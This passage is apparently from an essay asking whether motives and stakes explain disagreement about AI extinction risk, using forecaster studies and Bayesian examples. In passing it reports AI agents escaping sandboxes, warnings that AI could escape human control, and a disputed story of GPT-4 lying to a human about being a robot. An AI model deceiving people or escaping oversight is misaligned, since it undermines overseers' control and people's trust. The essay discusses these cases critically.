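Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set one standard for AI and adopted another once a machine met it. In October 2014 he said that describing the content of an image would be among the hardest things for a machine to do, and that the necessary research would take at least 20 years. A month later Google announced a system that could caption photographs, describing one as two pizzas on top of a stove. Poggio told The New Yorker that the system was only associating objects with words and did not understand what it saw. He admitted, however, that human intelligence might be the same kind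 of association, in which case he was wrong. He was also forecasting what AI could do, not how dangerous it was. His change of standard may have been reasonable, since people sometimes discover that a test was poor only after a machine passes it.

LeCun has neither raised his estimate nor clearly changed his reasons. He still makes the argument about goals that he made in 2019, and the break-in did not refute it. He has made an exception for mathematics and software, but he had already explained why those might be special. In January 2026 he was still saying that language models would never reach humanlike intelligence. That prediction could still clearly fail, which would test whether he changes his mind. Jordan told Cerf that superintelligence remains a science-fiction term, an objection similar to the one Jordan made in 2019 to the term "artificial intelligence".

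The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, is a mixed case. In September 2026 he told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. He didn't think machines were trying to take over, and he said nobody had convincingly explained how even a superintelligent machine would kill everyone. By November, in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote of a crisis that could affect all of us and wanted companies to withdraw AI agents with internet access until they could make them safe. He had complained since 2022 that language models were reckless and hard to control, so his reasons had not changed. He apparently became more worried about the harms he already expected, but he gave no new estimate for extinction. These positions are consistent, because agents escaping their sandboxes doesn't explain how AI would kill everyone.

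These few cases can't show how common each response is. People also rarely list all their reasons in an interview, so a reason that seems new may be one they already held. To apply the test properly, someone would have to ask researchers now for their estimate, their reasons and what would change their minds, then ask again in five years.

The same test applies to people who expect AI to transform the world soon. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year, according to Fortune (2026). If developers still have plenty of work in January 2027, Amodei can become less confident about how fast AI is changing the world, or he can find a reason not to count the forecast as wrong.

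## Incentives to exaggerate, and what a motive can prove

People can also gain by making AI sound more dangerous than it is. A company that says its AI might overpower humanity is telling investors that the AI is extraordinarily powerful. Its warnings might lead to safety rules that only large firms can afford, and they might distract the public from harm its products already do. Outside the companies, researchers and campaigners who work on AI catastrophe can win grants, readers and influence only if other people worry about it.

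In September 2026, within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for AI development to slow down because of the danger. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, asked whether these warnings were more hype to attract investment. She pointed out that the people who profit from the AI boom will probably profit from spending on AI safety too, but acknowledged that AI shares had fallen in the same few days. Shares fall for many reasons, but if the warnings were meant to attract investors, they don't seem to have worked on the stock market.

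Lennard's main complaint is that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing present harms, and that it came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Philosophers call this the Distraction Argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) restates it and other popular objections as explicit premises in order to test them.

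One of those premises must be that worry about extinction reduces worry about other things. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic AI risks became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about the public's concerns, but weaker evidence about legislators' priorities, because legislators have limited time to pass laws.

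The suspicion about safety rules is economically plausible. A rule that costs $20 million a year to follow would barely affect a company with $20 billion in revenue but would close a start-up with $20 million. But lawmakers can exempt small firms. California's SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI's president has also helped fund a campaign against candidates who favour strict rules, which would be odd if the company's leaders were warning of catastrophe in order to bring in such rules.

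Frightening stories also attract audiences, whether or not they are accurate. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television viewers that GPT-4, unable to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots, had hired a human to solve it and lied about being a robot. One host called the story terrifying. Amanda Gefter's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) compares his account with transcripts of the test and calls it "wildly misleading". Harari may have believed it, but when a story gets a strong reaction, people have a reason to repeat it and little reason to check the transcripts.

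### Company heads who warn and race

If a large stake makes people give a danger less weight, the heads of AI companies should be among the least worried people in the industry, since they have the most money and status to lose. Umoh describes the opposite in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*. Altman told Fortune that AI could escape human control and argued for pacing its development. Amodei published an essay saying companies must slow down their most powerful models so that safety work can catch up. Both men's companies kept building more powerful AI.

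Altman warned about AI before he had an AI product to sell, which is evidence against the idea that the companies' warnings are advertisements. In a February 2015 blog post, months before he helped found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The fear may still have been useful soon afterwards, when OpenAI was recruiting people who shared it.

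Another possibility is that company heads believe what they say but see no point in stopping alone. Suppose one of them thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if every company races ahead, 19% if only hers stops, and 10% if they all slow down. She can call for a joint slowdown and keep racing until she gets one, without contradicting herself. This fits Amodei's proposal because, as Umoh points out, his limits depend on the whole industry and not on Anthropic acting alone.

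A joint slowdown would also suit a company that was ahead and wanted to stay there. A sacrifice that a company made alone would be better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic has said that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and doing so while its rivals carried on would be such a sacrifice.

A warning can also protect the person who gives it. If something goes wrong, a company head who warned about it can say that nobody listened. Umoh sees a similar problem with employees who resign. The longer they worked on something they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from an attempt to excuse their past.

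Selection probably explains a good deal too. In 2015 most researchers thought human-level AI was far off, and few people would have started a company to build it unless they expected it to be extremely powerful. Anyone who expected that had an obvious reason to think it might be dangerous. The founders' worry would then predate their stake in the company, though the stake could still have reduced it. Someone who would have put the chance of catastrophe at 40% as a professor might put it at 20% as a chief executive, which would still alarm most people.

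A stake might also bias a different belief, such as a company head's confidence that the world is safer with her company in the lead. She may be right, but this is the belief she most needs, because it lets her acknowledge the danger and keep her job.

This last explanation should make us uneasy, however, because if we call executives biased when they deny the danger and biased about something else when they admit it, nothing they say could contradict our theory. The warnings do show that even a huge stake doesn't reliably make people deny the danger.

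### Each side explains the other

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used language models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI between 2018 and April 2025. They sorted the premises of each argument into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and value judgments. They then paired optimistic arguments about extinction with pessimistic ones and looked for the root of each disagreement, a conflict that didn't depend on any other.

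In a version revised in September 2026, they found 7,477 pairs in which they could locate the conflict. On average, 40% of the root disagreements in a pair concerned cause and effect, 26% concerned forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagreed about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether humanity's record of finding countermeasures is relevant when the first failure might leave no chance to recover.

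Speakers on both sides also used motives to explain their opponents' views. Six pessimists argued that people are complacent about AI, in part because researchers find the risks unsettling and respond with "motivated cognition, self-censorship, or denial". One optimist attributed the warnings to men in science who are used to being the cleverest person around and feel threatened by a cleverer machine. The arguments of up to four other optimists included the claim that people can use fear of AI to control regulation.

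These numbers are small, so accusations about motives seem to play only a minor part in what podcast guests say, though motives could still play a larger part in what they believe. Ziva Kunda argues that people build a reasoned case for the conclusions they want to reach, and such a case would consist of the same sort of causal claims and forecasts that Truong and colleagues found. Truong and colleagues also don't assume that the guests, who were prominent people speaking in public, were sincere.

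Even a correct accusation that someone has a motive would not make their argument about AI any weaker or stronger. Judging a claim by the origin of the belief rather than the reasons for it is called the genetic fallacy. Anxiety may lead a man to think his brakes are failing, and he may still be right. Saccharin was safe, although its makers had strong reasons to want it to be.

Kumar, Themelis and others in a research group at Boston University try to avoid this fallacy in a 2026 essay. They say that company heads have "drunk their own Kool-Aid", but they are more interested in the critics. They think writers, artists and academics whose work AI threatens have accepted weak arguments against it, such as the claim that using chatbots does serious damage to the climate. By their calculation, a year of heavy use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with the average American's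 total of 14 tonnes. They say the critics' motives don't refute the critics' arguments, and they spend most of the essay on the arguments.

Their example also shows that a motive may predict little about what someone believes. A writer who fears for her job has a reason to believe that AI is harmful, but also a reason to believe that it is too unreliable to replace her. An AI that can't write a decent article seems unlikely to be able to take over the world, so her fear for her job could either raise or lower her estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

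Most appeals to motive in this debate have the same problem. An AI engineer who says the danger is small can be accused of protecting her income, and one who says it is large can be accused of advertising her product. Since a motive can be found for either answer, it doesn't explain why she gave the one she did. The same accusations could be made about nuclear power or genetic engineering, so we learn nothing specific to AI from them.

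### When the witness has a stake

Rejecting an argument because of its source is a mistake, known as the genetic fallacy, when people can check the argument for themselves. If an engineer points out a flaw in a safety test, her motive doesn't change whether the flaw exists. But most people can't examine an unreleased AI system, so they have to decide how far to trust someone who has. That person's stake then matters, because it affects how likely they would be to make the same claim even if it were false.

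Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain AI system is dangerous, and a disinterested expert who has examined it says it is safe. Such an expert would call a safe system safe 90% of the time and a dangerous one safe 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, she would call 810 of the 900 safe ones safe, along with 20 of the 100 dangerous ones. So 20 of the 830 systems she calls safe are dangerous, and her verdict should lower the reader's estimate from 10% to about 2.4%.

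Now suppose the expert owns shares in the company. She still calls safe systems safe 90% of the time, but she says the same about 60% of the dangerous ones. Of the 870 systems she calls safe, 60 are dangerous, so her reassurance should lower the reader's estimate only to 6.9%.

If this expert warns him instead, she is speaking against her own interest. She warns about 40% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, so her warning should raise his estimate to 31%. But if her warning also helps to sell the system, she might warn about 70% of dangerous systems and 50% of safe ones, and her warning should then raise his estimate only to 13%.

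| What the expert says | If the system is dangerous | If it is safe | Likelihood ratio for danger | Reader's estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe", with no stake | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 2.4% |
| "Safe", with a stake in its being safe | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 6.9% |
| "Dangerous", against her interest | 40% | 10% | 4 | 31% |
| "Dangerous", when the warning also sells | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 13% |

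In each case, the expert's stake makes their word weaker evidence, but it doesn't make it evidence for the opposite claim. A reader who becomes more worried because the person calling a system safe is an AI company's scientist has usually made a mistake. The reader would be right only if such scientists were more likely to call a system safe when it was dangerous than when it was safe. This could happen if companies with safe systems didn't bother to reassure anyone.

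A stake in the answer can still make someone's word almost useless as evidence. Barnes and Bero found that reviewers with tobacco industry links called passive smoking harmless 94% of the time, although it is harmful. Even if such reviewers always called harmless things harmless, their reassurance would lower a 10% estimate of the chance that something is harmful only to 9.5%.

With the figures in the table, the shareholder's warning is less convincing than the disinterested expert's, even though people often say that a warning against the speaker's own interest is especially convincing. The disinterested expert would warn about 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, so her warning would raise the reader's estimate to 47%, compared with 31% for the shareholder's. The shareholder's warning would be more convincing only if her stake made her much more careful about false alarms. If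 she warned about just 2% of safe systems instead of 10%, her warning would raise the reader's estimate to 69%.

When the head of an AI company gives the warning, the reader may not know whether it costs her money or makes her money. If he thinks the two equally likely, he should average the last two rows of the table. The chance of a warning is then 55% if the system is dangerous and 30% if it is safe, which raises his estimate of the danger to 17%. The increase is modest, but it is enough that he shouldn't dismiss the warning as marketing.

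He should also consider whether the opinions he hears are independent. If ten shareholders examined the system separately and all called it safe, his estimate should fall to 0.2%. But if they all read the same internal report and have the same reason to believe it, their ten opinions may count for little more than one, and his estimate should stay close to 6.9%. The same applies to ten campaigners who learned about the danger from one another.

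### Eight weeks of argument

If motives were the main reason people disagree about AI danger, we might expect people with little at stake to agree once they had studied the question together. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies that come close to testing this. In the first, a 2022 tournament, experts on various threats to humanity debated with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts up to about two years ahead.

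According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. Some participants blamed the format, because written comments took a lot of time and often got slow replies. Others suspected that team loyalty had made people stubborn.

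The Forecasting Research Institute then recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and had them work on the question for eight weeks in spring 2023, through video calls and written discussion. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on it, and the 11 worried experts 31 hours. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or something comparable, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. But many participants said the discussion wasn't what had changed their estimate.

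The two groups understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. They also largely agreed about how capable AI would become, and both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

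The institute traces much of this to different worldviews. The sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the idea that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did when humans spread across the continents. This group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see real AI systems do something dangerous.

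As far as anyone knows, most of the superforecasters had no job or shares in AI to protect, yet their estimates were among the lowest that any group has given. People can evidently think the danger is small without a financial stake, which is some evidence against motives as the main explanation. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. A general view of how fragile the world is might explain all three estimates, while a stake in AI wouldn't explain the one for nuclear war.

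The worried experts arguably had more at stake than the sceptics. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation funding the project, had recommended some of them. Others came through the effective altruism movement, where many people see AI as one of the world's most urgent problems. One reader of the institute's summary pointed out that if these experts are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by raising her estimate from 0.1% to 2%. This is a fair reason to give the experts' testimony less weight. But they may have joined the movement because they were already worried, and having a stake in the answer doesn't make their arguments weaker.

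The superforecasters may have had motives too. They have a reputation for not being carried away by dramatic predictions, and they presumably dread a catastrophe as much as anyone. The two groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included very bad outcomes short of extinction. The sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. Someone who found the danger painful to think about might well accept it more easily if it were centuries away, but someone who simply thought that the world changes slowly would give the same answers.

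Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. If those peers are well informed, their change of mind is good evidence, but it would also make changing one's own mind less embarrassing. The finding is therefore as consistent with group loyalty as with honest reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute lists motivated reasoning as one of several possible reasons why so much discussion achieved so little.

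Paying people for accuracy might remove these motives in a laboratory, but it can't for forecasts of extinction, because nobody could collect the prize for being right. Short-term forecasts are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 tournament questions that now have answers. Both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

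Wishful thinking might seem to explain the superforecasters' larger errors about AI, but it would also be a natural explanation for both groups' excessive optimism about green technology, where slow change would have been the better guess. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The participants who had forecast the near future best were about as worried about 2100 as the rest, so accuracy so far does little to help us decide which group to believe.
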